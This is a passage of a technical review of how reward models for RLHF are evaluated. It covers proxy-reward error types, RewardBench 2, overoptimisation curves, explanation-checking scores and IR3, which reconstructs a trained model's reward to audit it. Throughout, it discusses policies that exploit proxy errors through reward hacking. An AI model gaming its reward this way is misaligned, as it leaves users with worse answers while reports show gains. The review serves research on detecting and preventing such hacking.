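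From this analysis, Shang and colleagues derive five types of error.

| Error in the proxy reward | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad response scored above the best one | None | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| Bad response given a middling score | More likely than the best response at the start | Harmful: can stall learning |
| Wrong score that is below the starting average | Not the best response | Usually harmless |
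| Wrong score for a very unlikely response | Limited training time | Harmless |
| Mediocre response scored too low | More likely than the best response at the start | Can speed up learning |

The second type produces high regret without hacking. The policy settles on a bad response with a middling score, although another response has higher proxy and true rewards. An auditor who looked only for proxy gains at the expense of true reward could miss this.

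The fourth type is compatible with the error-regret mismatch, which arises from errors on rare responses, because the effect of such errors depends on the amount of optimisation. Shang and colleagues prove that rare errors barely affect the policy up to a given training time, but their bound requires the errors to be exponentially rarer as that time increases. The same error can therefore be harmless in a short training run but serious in a long one, or under best-of-n with many draws.

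By the main theorem, the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. If the best and mediocre responses have similar features, learning one can help the model learn the other, and giving the mediocre response a low score may then be a mistake.

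Shang and colleagues tested the theory in practice by training four language models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They modified pairwise accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the rejected responses all score below the language model's average. For most models, this version predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. The rank correlation was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. The theory evidently identifies some harmless errors but leaves out much of what makes a reward model useful.

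A second experiment tested the stalling effect directly. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

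### What a test set must cover

A test set should contain the responses that optimisation will make common. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) propose weighting each squared error by $e^{r/\beta}$ in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. This gives more weight to high-reward responses, as training does. They analyse two versions, in which $r$ is either the observed true reward or a preliminary learned reward. Their proofs assume a simplified reward that depends on a single direction in the input, but the weighting is easy to apply elsewhere.

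The weighted error depends heavily on the choice of $r$. In the last row of the first table, the unweighted average error is 0.01. Weighting by the learned reward gives an average absolute error of 10.5, which exposes the problem. Weighting by the true reward gives 0.004, because the flawed response has a low true reward and so gets little weight. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-value responses. A test set also needs bad responses that the proxy scores as highly as good ones.

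Weighting sampled responses can't reveal a flaw that none of them has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest choosing between reward models without training on them, by using weighted reference responses to estimate the true reward each trained policy would get. They find that fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt are usually enough, though more are needed when the penalty is weak. But in the last row of the table, a sample of that size often contains no flawed response, and the estimated change in true reward is then zero instead of −0.95.

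Responses from the trained policy are much more informative about overrated behaviour than responses from the reference policy. If raters can recognise the flaw and find none in 1,000 responses from a policy, they can be 95% confident that the policy gives the flawed response less than about 0.3% of the time. This bound directly limits the harm when the sample comes from the trained policy. But if the reference policy gave the flawed response 0.3% of the time, a KL-trained policy could still give it 98% of the time, with the same reward and penalty as in the last row. A developer who weakens the penalty or trains for longer needs a new sample, because the policy has changed.

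Samples from the trained policy contain few underrated responses, because training makes them rarer. To find them, the test set needs excellent responses from other sources, such as experts or stronger models. It should also include mediocre responses that the starting policy gives often, because their scores affect whether learning stalls. A general benchmark may contain few responses of either kind. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, predicted training results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training set.

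## Reward-model benchmarks: does accuracy predict the quality of the trained model?

A developer who lacks the time to build such a test set can look up a reward model's score on a public benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts with good and bad responses. The responses come from ordinary models that nobody optimised against the reward model under test, so a reward model can score well and still have errors that optimisation exploits. Researchers measure how much this matters by training policies on many reward models and correlating the policies' performance with the benchmark scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. Later benchmarks were designed to predict policy performance better.

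### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response bad | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaks a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program checked the rule |
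| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies with a harmful request | Written criteria and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers a slightly different question | Models answered altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | Manual check |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones. The reward model scores all four and passes if the good response scores highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the good response first only 73% of the time (0.9³), so accuracy here is lower than pairwise accuracy.

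Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored right answers. A reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" loses points, because training on it would reduce the variety of answers for no benefit.

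The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. About 70% of the prompts come from users' chats that no earlier benchmark had used. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common language-model tests, since shared prompts could inflate the correlation between the benchmark and those tests.

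### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models using best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on example answers, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The average result across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models were independent, but many of them share a starting model or training data.

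When stronger models wrote the 16 responses, so many answers were correct that the choice between responses mattered little, and the test no longer separated good reward models from bad ones. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak policy under light optimisation.

For the reinforcement-learning test, they trained the same policy on each of 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They call a reward model on-policy if it started from the same lineage of models as the policy, though in reinforcement learning the term more often describes data that the current policy generated. The table groups the reward models by lineage and by whether their training prompts matched those used in PPO. The policy's average score was 54.1 before training. The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so their levels aren't comparable.

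| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, matching prompts, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| On-policy, matching prompts, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| On-policy, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

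The benchmark does identify the poor reward models, including some that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Among the nine decent ones, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the models trained with them using PPO perform almost the same. A model trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model reached 60.3, so the data or the policy may be limiting performance, rather than the reward models.

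The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, also performed best of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling. But the policy trained on it with PPO scored 54.5, barely above its starting score. The reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in later training. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. In the bottom two rows of the table, a higher benchmark score goes with a lower PPO result in all five cases. The experiments don't establish why, and five reward models are too few to separate the effect of the starting model from that of the prompts.

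Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model. This fits their results, although the choice among decent recipes seems to matter little in this setting, judging by the nine on-policy models.

For each reward model, the PPO results show the best checkpoint across several training settings, as measured on the downstream tasks. This limits what the results can show about reward hacking, because if a policy improved and then collapsed, only the improvement appears in the table. A developer without access to the true reward could not have chosen the checkpoint this way.

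### What a narrow range does to a correlation

A correlation depends on how widely the reward models differ, as well as on how well the benchmark works. Suppose the benchmark score and the downstream result have a linear relation with constant scatter, and the correlation over a broad population is $r$. If a sample's scores have a standard deviation $u$ times as large, the expected correlation in that sample is

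$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 1/3$, the correlation falls to 0.41, though the benchmark is exactly as informative about any given difference in score.

Across the twelve on-policy reward models with matching prompts, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88. The nine decent models have about 0.31 times the spread, so the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of 0.5 for them. The actual correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.49. So the narrow range explains much of the fall. The rest may be due to the levelling-off that Malik and colleagues describe or to chance. Two of the nine have the same starting model, preference data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their PPO results differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the whole range.

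The choice of reward models can even reverse the sign of the correlation, which is 0.72 over all 17 models but −0.72 without the three poor ones. The negative correlation is more relevant to developers, who seldom choose between a decent reward model and one trained on reversed preferences, but it mostly reflects the mismatch between reward model and policy.

Small samples also make it hard to say which benchmark is better. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, reports a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, correspond to nine reward models, which is too few for a difference of 0.067 between the correlations to favour either benchmark. The best-of-n results also measure only how similar the chosen responses are to a reference counsellor's.

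### R-Align: checking the reward model's reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose between two responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is warm and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the first because of its bullet points chooses the right response for the wrong reason. A policy trained on it might learn to add bullet points.

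Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, write a reference explanation for each pair in three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, it combined the annotators' own comments. Gemini then judged whether the reward model's explanation contained the decisive point of the reference. The F-Score is the share of all pairs on which both the label and the explanation are right:

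$$\text{F-Score} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct labels with a wrong explanation}).$$

RRM-32B, for instance, labelled 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but 59.0% of those correct labels had a wrong explanation, so its F-Score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy, 74.1%, and an F-Score of 44.5%. Lai and colleagues used PPO to train a Qwen3-8B policy with each as the reward model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

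Across the reward models used to train policies, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.366 with the trained policy's average result, and the F-Score had a correlation of 0.947. The paper gives neither uncertainty intervals nor the number of reward models. Both correlations are consistent with results for the seven models below if the policy trained on RRM-32B averaged about 54.8.

| Reward model | Label accuracy | F-Score | Policy's average result |
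|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labels and explanations | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on labels and explanations | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

With seven models, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals for the correlation with the results of −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score. The F-Score is therefore very probably related to the results in this group, but the correlation for label accuracy could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive.

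Most of the contrast comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the F-Score. RRM-32B belongs in the comparison because developers want to foresee a deteriorating policy. But Lai and colleagues devised the F-Score after seeing that policy deteriorate, so RRM-32B isn't an independent test of it. The other six are versions of two Qwen models, and two of the six were trained to raise their F-Scores. Qwen3-14B is a small exception to the correlation, since training it on labels lowered its F-Score by 4.4 points but its policy did slightly better.

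The F-Score also doesn't apply to reward models that output only a number, and it treats the written explanation as the real basis of the choice, which it may not be. It relies on Gemini to write the reference and judge the match. Human annotators checked 53 of Gemini's judgments, all on explanations by one model, and agreed well with them (an F1 score of 0.90). The measure should be tested on a few dozen reward models that come from different developers and didn't influence its design.

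### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether a reward model can recognise what a particular user wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met the user's stated needs and one that avoided them. Human raters found both kinds of answer good in general. The best reward model reached about 76% accuracy in its best domain.

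Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to optimise Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. A larger language model scored the responses on how well they met each user's needs. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

The data don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. They report rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.26 for six models, but a random ordering reaches 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time. They also report NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, of 0.92 and 0.93. These scores are high partly because a random ordering of six models averages 0.70, and partly because the same model, internlm2-7b, came first on the benchmark and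 in both tests.

The paper gives 95% intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each model's accuracy in each domain. These intervals cover the uncertainty from using roughly a thousand response pairs, but not the uncertainty from using six reward models, which is what matters for the correlation. Adding more pairs would narrow the intervals without affecting the uncertainty from using six models.

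The least accurate of the six reward models, internlm2-1.8b, averaged 54%, close to guessing, yet it came second in both downstream tests. The PPO policy trained on it scored 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the untrained policy and 0.08 for the policy trained on internlm2-20b, which had an accuracy of 66%. In the arts domain, four of the six PPO policies scored below the untrained policy, whereas best-of-16 improved on the untrained policy with every reward model in every domain.

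PPO ran without a KL penalty in these experiments. The benchmark's answers come from a much stronger model than the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, so a reward model's accuracy on them may be only weakly related to its accuracy on the odd responses such a policy produces under strong optimisation.

### Plotting the true reward as optimisation gets stronger

A researcher can optimise against the learned reward by increasing amounts and measure the true reward at each stage, rather than predict the outcome from a fixed test set. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted proxy reward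 models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from its starting level:

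$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh it. Both parameters differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 draws, and the gain disappears at $d = 4$, or about 24 million draws. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

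Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. They also found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, whatever their size. So a test-set statistic can be a reasonable guide when every reward model has the same design and the test pairs come from the policy that will be optimised, but public benchmarks meet neither condition.

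### Turning the curve into a score

Curves are hard to compare across many reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce each pair of curves to one number. They fit the best-of-n formula to the true reward, giving $f$, and to the proxy reward, giving $g$. The degree of over-optimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

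$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the distance from the starting policy and $k$ the largest distance tested. Suppose the proxy curve is $x(1 - 0.05x)$ and the test goes up to 1,024 draws. If the true curve is $x(1 - 0.1x)$, $\gamma$ is 0.10. If it is $x(1 - 0.3x)$, which peaks at about 43 draws, $\gamma$ is 0.79.

$\gamma$ can be high even when optimisation does no harm, because the area under $f$ is also small for a reward model that barely improves the true reward. $\gamma$ also depends on how the researcher puts the two rewards on a common scale. Gao and colleagues had found that the formula did not describe proxy rewards well, so the fitted $g$ may be somewhat inaccurate.

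Kim and colleagues tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where the true reward can be whether the answer is correct. $\gamma$ was closely related to accuracy under best-of-64, as expected, because both measurements use best-of-n and some of the same problems. Its relation to PPO results is better evidence, with $r^2$ above 0.7 (a correlation of at least 0.84 in absolute value).

They then asked which cheap benchmark designs predict $\gamma$. The table shows some of the 16 they tried, with one of their two policies.

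| Good responses | Bad responses | What counts as correct | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without preference training | Good beats bad | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without preference training | Good beats bad | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Good beats bad | 0.82 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of the nine pairs in order | 0.89 |
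| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every good one beats every bad one | 0.94 |

The first row shows the design of the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the rewritten ones, so a reward model can often pick the good response by length or style without checking the mathematics. Using bad responses from many models makes such shortcuts less useful. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models and uses three bad responses per prompt.

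The benchmark design that best predicts $\gamma$ differs from the one that best predicts PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ but 0.74 for PPO, while another had more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should use $\gamma$ as a check and not as the target. With 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could be due to chance, but the advice is still sound because $\gamma$ describes one optimisation method on one set of problems.

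### Cost, the optimiser and the stand-in

RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. Measuring $\gamma$ took more than 500,000 inferences per reward model, since each of 500 problems needed 1,024 scored responses. The responses can be reused, but each new reward model has to score them again. A curve for reinforcement learning requires a training run for each reward model, with evaluations during training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard but prohibitively expensive for routine use. A sensible compromise is to reject bad reward models with a benchmark and do full training runs only for the few that remain.

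That test should use the optimisation method the developer plans to use. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Testing with a different method can give badly misleading results. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, a developer relying on a best-of-16 test would have chosen the reward model whose policy hardly improved under PPO.

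A curve also applies only to the reward model and starting policy that produced it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of refitting the reward model and retraining the policy, again with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation diminished over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

The hardest limitation to remove is the use of a stand-in for the true reward. An over-optimisation curve based on a gold reward model shows only where the proxy differs from that model. If both reward confident-sounding mistakes, the answers get worse without the curve showing it. Checking answers against known solutions avoids this problem, but only for tasks that have them.

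Human judgment can replace the gold reward model. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a test of this kind with nine reward models. The researchers used each one to choose preferred responses from 128,000 written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a copy of Llama on those choices. The public compared the resulting models in 12,190 votes. This test gives one point per reward model instead of a curve. The nine policies also learned from a fixed set of responses, so they had less opportunity to learn to produce what their reward models overrate than a policy that generates new responses throughout training.

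A single number can hide a problem even when it measures the true reward accurately. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robot policies trained on rewards from models that watch video. Task success rose during training while a specific kind of failure became more common, and the researchers saw both only because the simulator recorded them separately from the reward. A plot of task success alone would have shown no over-optimisation, so a developer who knows which failures to watch for should also plot how often each one occurs.

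## IR3: comparing a reconstructed reward with the reward used in training

An auditor who has a trained model but not its reward function must infer the reward from the model's behaviour. In *IR³* (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification), Beigi and colleagues do this by comparing the trained model's responses with those of the reference policy. They then search the inferred reward for signs of reward hacking, which makes sense only if the inferred reward resembles the one used in training.

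### Picking out the trained model's response

Beigi and colleagues call their method contrastive inverse reinforcement learning. For each prompt $x$, they put one response from the trained model among $K$ responses from the reference policy, with $K = 4$ by default. They then train a network to give the trained model's response the highest score. The method needs samples from both models but no access to the training reward or logs.

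The method assumes that the trained model, $\pi_E$, is the best policy for its reward under a KL penalty, so $\pi_E(y \mid x)$ is again $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ directly would require a sum over every possible response. To see why the method avoids this, suppose that response $y_i$ came from the trained model and the others from the reference policy. The probability of drawing this set of responses is

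$$\pi_E(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x) \;=\; e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{Z(x)}\prod_{j=0}^{K}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x).$$

Everything after the dot is the same whichever response came from the trained model. All positions are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' theorem we divide this expression by its sum over all positions. The common factor cancels, leaving

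$$P(y_i \text{ is the trained model's}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability for the correct response. When $K = 1$, this average is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the trained model's response as the chosen one.

For example, suppose training raised the probability of response A from 20% to 40% and lowered that of response B from 50% to 25%. An auditor sees A and B and knows that each model wrote one of them. The chance that the trained model wrote A and the reference policy wrote B is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The probability that the trained model wrote A is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%. To predict this probability, the network has to score A higher than B by log 4, or about 1.4.

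Ma and Collins (2018) analysed this kind of loss for language modelling in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*. They proved that with enough data it finds the right probabilities for any $K \geq 1$, if the network is flexible enough and the comparison distribution gives every response some probability. A larger $K$ mainly reduces noise. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, the Spearman correlation with the training reward was 0.86 for $K = 1$, 0.89 for $K = 4$ and 0.90 for $K = 16$, but training with $K = 16$ took almost four times as long as with $K = 4$. The amount of data mattered more, with the correlation rising from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, though 100,000 pairs brought no further gain.

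The assumption that the trained model is optimal is more doubtful. On two tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, and models trained with PPO fell well short of it. More samples can't correct the resulting error in the inferred reward.

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities could measure this error separately by computing the logarithm of $\pi_E/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each response and comparing it with the network's scores within each prompt. Beigi and colleagues compare the scores with the training reward, so their results combine both errors.

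### The missing constant and the missing scale

As with preference comparisons, adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The log of the ratio of two responses' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so two networks that give the same probabilities for every set of responses must agree on all score differences within a prompt. The data therefore determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt.

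Ma and Collins also analysed a loss for classifying single responses by source. It works only if the network can also learn $\log Z(x)$ for every prompt, which is a much stronger requirement. Even then, the network would learn the log-ratio of the two models, and the training reward's own constant would remain unknown.

The method doesn't recover the scale of the reward either. Beigi and colleagues drop $\beta$ between their formula for the policy and their formula for the reward, so their network learns $R/\beta$. If the original training used $\beta = 0.1$, differences in the inferred reward are ten times as large as in the training reward. Training a new model on the inferred reward with the same $\beta$ would give the reward ten times the intended weight relative to the KL penalty. They mention no rescaling. The PPO settings they list for later experiments adjust the KL penalty automatically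 to keep the divergence near a target, which would largely remove the problem.

A training reward fitted to comparisons has arbitrary constants of its own. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that these make the median or minimum of several reward models' scores meaningless. They fix this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Reward models fitted to labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, don't have these arbitrary constants.

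### What pooling prompts does to a correlation

A correlation over responses to many prompts therefore depends partly on constants that the method can't recover. Suppose half the variance of each reward comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between responses to the same prompt. The pooled Pearson correlation is then the average of the correlation between the prompts' mean rewards and the correlation within prompts. If the inferred reward correlates perfectly with the training reward within every prompt but its constants are unrelated to the training reward's, the pooled correlation is 0.50. If the constants match perfectly, a correlation of only 0.78 within prompts gives a pooled correlation of 0.89. If prompts account for three quarters of the variance, a correlation of 0.56 within prompts gives the same pooled value.

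Researchers who evaluate machine translation have the same problem when they compare automatic quality scores with human ratings. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a correlation pooled over all translations from the average of separate correlations for each source text. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports results for a scoring program that received only the source text, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. Its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.262, which placed it 13th of 26 programs, but its average correlation within texts was 0.

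Averaging separate correlations has its own drawback. If a text has few translations and they are almost equally good, trivial differences can produce a correlation near 1 or −1. DiIanni and Deutsch instead compute the difference in score for every pair of translations of the same text, and correlate these differences over all texts at once. In the notation for rewards, this is the correlation between

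$$R(x,y) - R(x,y') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat R(x,y) - \hat R(x,y').$$

When every prompt has the same number of responses, the result is the same as subtracting each prompt's average and then pooling. For single responses, the STARC standardisation also amounts to this. When DiIanni and Deutsch added a random constant to all scores for each text, their measure didn't change but the ordinary pooled correlation fell. A single extreme outlier strongly affects their measure.

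Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they pooled prompts or corrected for the constants. If they pooled without correcting, their correlations may understate the agreement within prompts, because nothing in the loss makes the network's constants match those of the training reward. But the network starts from a pretrained language encoder and may, for example, give low scores to all responses to a hostile prompt. If the training reward does the same, the pooled correlations would overstate the agreement.

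### Agreement with five known reward models

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five public reward models and tried to recover each one from the resulting behaviour. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The 95% intervals are about ±0.01 to ±0.02 for the correlations and less than one percentage point for the other two statistics.

| Training reward | Spearman | Pearson | Pairwise accuracy | Top-10% agreement |
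|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in all configurations, but only one of the five Spearman correlations and three of the Pearson correlations reach 0.89. The abstract's figure of 0.89 is correct as an average of the Pearson correlations.

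The four statistics rank the reward models in the same order. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the Pearson correlation would determine the other three statistics, so they would add no information. Pearson correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 would then imply Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 and pairwise accuracies of 83% to 86%, close to the values in the table. The largest departure is ArmoRM-8B's Spearman correlation, which is 0.81 rather than the 0.85 expected under normality. A few extreme responses may be raising its Pearson correlation.

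Pairwise accuracy has the advantage that the missing constants can't affect it if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, as is usual for preference judgments.

Of the four statistics, only top-10% agreement is surprising. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the reported correlations would imply agreement between 63% and 70%. The reported values are around 90%, which would require a Pearson correlation of about 0.99 under the same assumption. Beigi and colleagues consider this statistic particularly important because hacking occurs among high-reward responses. The inferred reward is much more accurate at the top than the correlations suggest if they computed agreement within prompts. If they pooled prompts, both rewards may just give high scores to the same few prompts, in which case the overlap is weak evidence of how they rank the responses to any one prompt. Even high agreement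 within prompts can miss an exploit that makes up one response in a thousand.

### Training a new model on the inferred reward

Beigi and colleagues considered these statistics insufficient because an inferred reward can match the training reward on average but differ where the reward most influences training. So they trained a new model from the reference policy, using the inferred reward and the original PPO settings, and compared it with the first trained model. The reward gap is the first model's average training reward minus the new model's. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the two models' responses, so 50% means it favored neither model overall.

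| Training reward | KL divergence | Reward gap | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Ultra | 0.021 ± 0.02 | 0.06 | 49.2% ± 1.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.023 ± 0.02 | 0.10 | 48.9% ± 2.0 |
| RM-HH | 0.025 ± 0.03 | 0.13 | 48.5% ± 2.2 |
| RM-Safe | 0.028 ± 0.03 | 0.16 | 47.8% ± 2.3 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.034 ± 0.04 | 0.26 | 45.8% ± 2.5 |

The order is again the same, so the retraining test didn't reveal a reward that correlates well but trains badly. Three of the five win rates are within 2% of 50%, although the paper's introduction gives that range for all of them. For ArmoRM-8B, the interval excludes 50%, so GPT-4 preferred the original model.

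A second experiment compares the method with two simpler ways of copying the trained model. Imitation learning trains the reference policy on the trained model's responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, adjusts the policy to favour the trained model's responses over the reference policy's, and it uses no separate reward network. The share of the gain is calculated from the rewards in the table.

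| Model | KL divergence from trained model | Training reward | Share of reward gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 0% | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 68% | 38.5% |
| Inferred reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 94% | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 99% | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 0 | 4.55 | 100% | 50.0% |

Beigi and colleagues write that their retrained models recover 96–99% of the gain, but the average here is 94%, since (4.41 − 2.15)/(4.55 − 2.15) = 0.94. More importantly, the model trained on the inferred reward is still about half as far from the original trained model as the reference policy was. Imitation learning recovered two thirds of the reward gain while its KL divergence hardly changed. Different behaviour can earn the same reward, so a small reward gap is weak evidence that the new model behaves like the original. DPO did better on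 all three measures, but Beigi and colleagues wanted a separate reward network that they could analyse.

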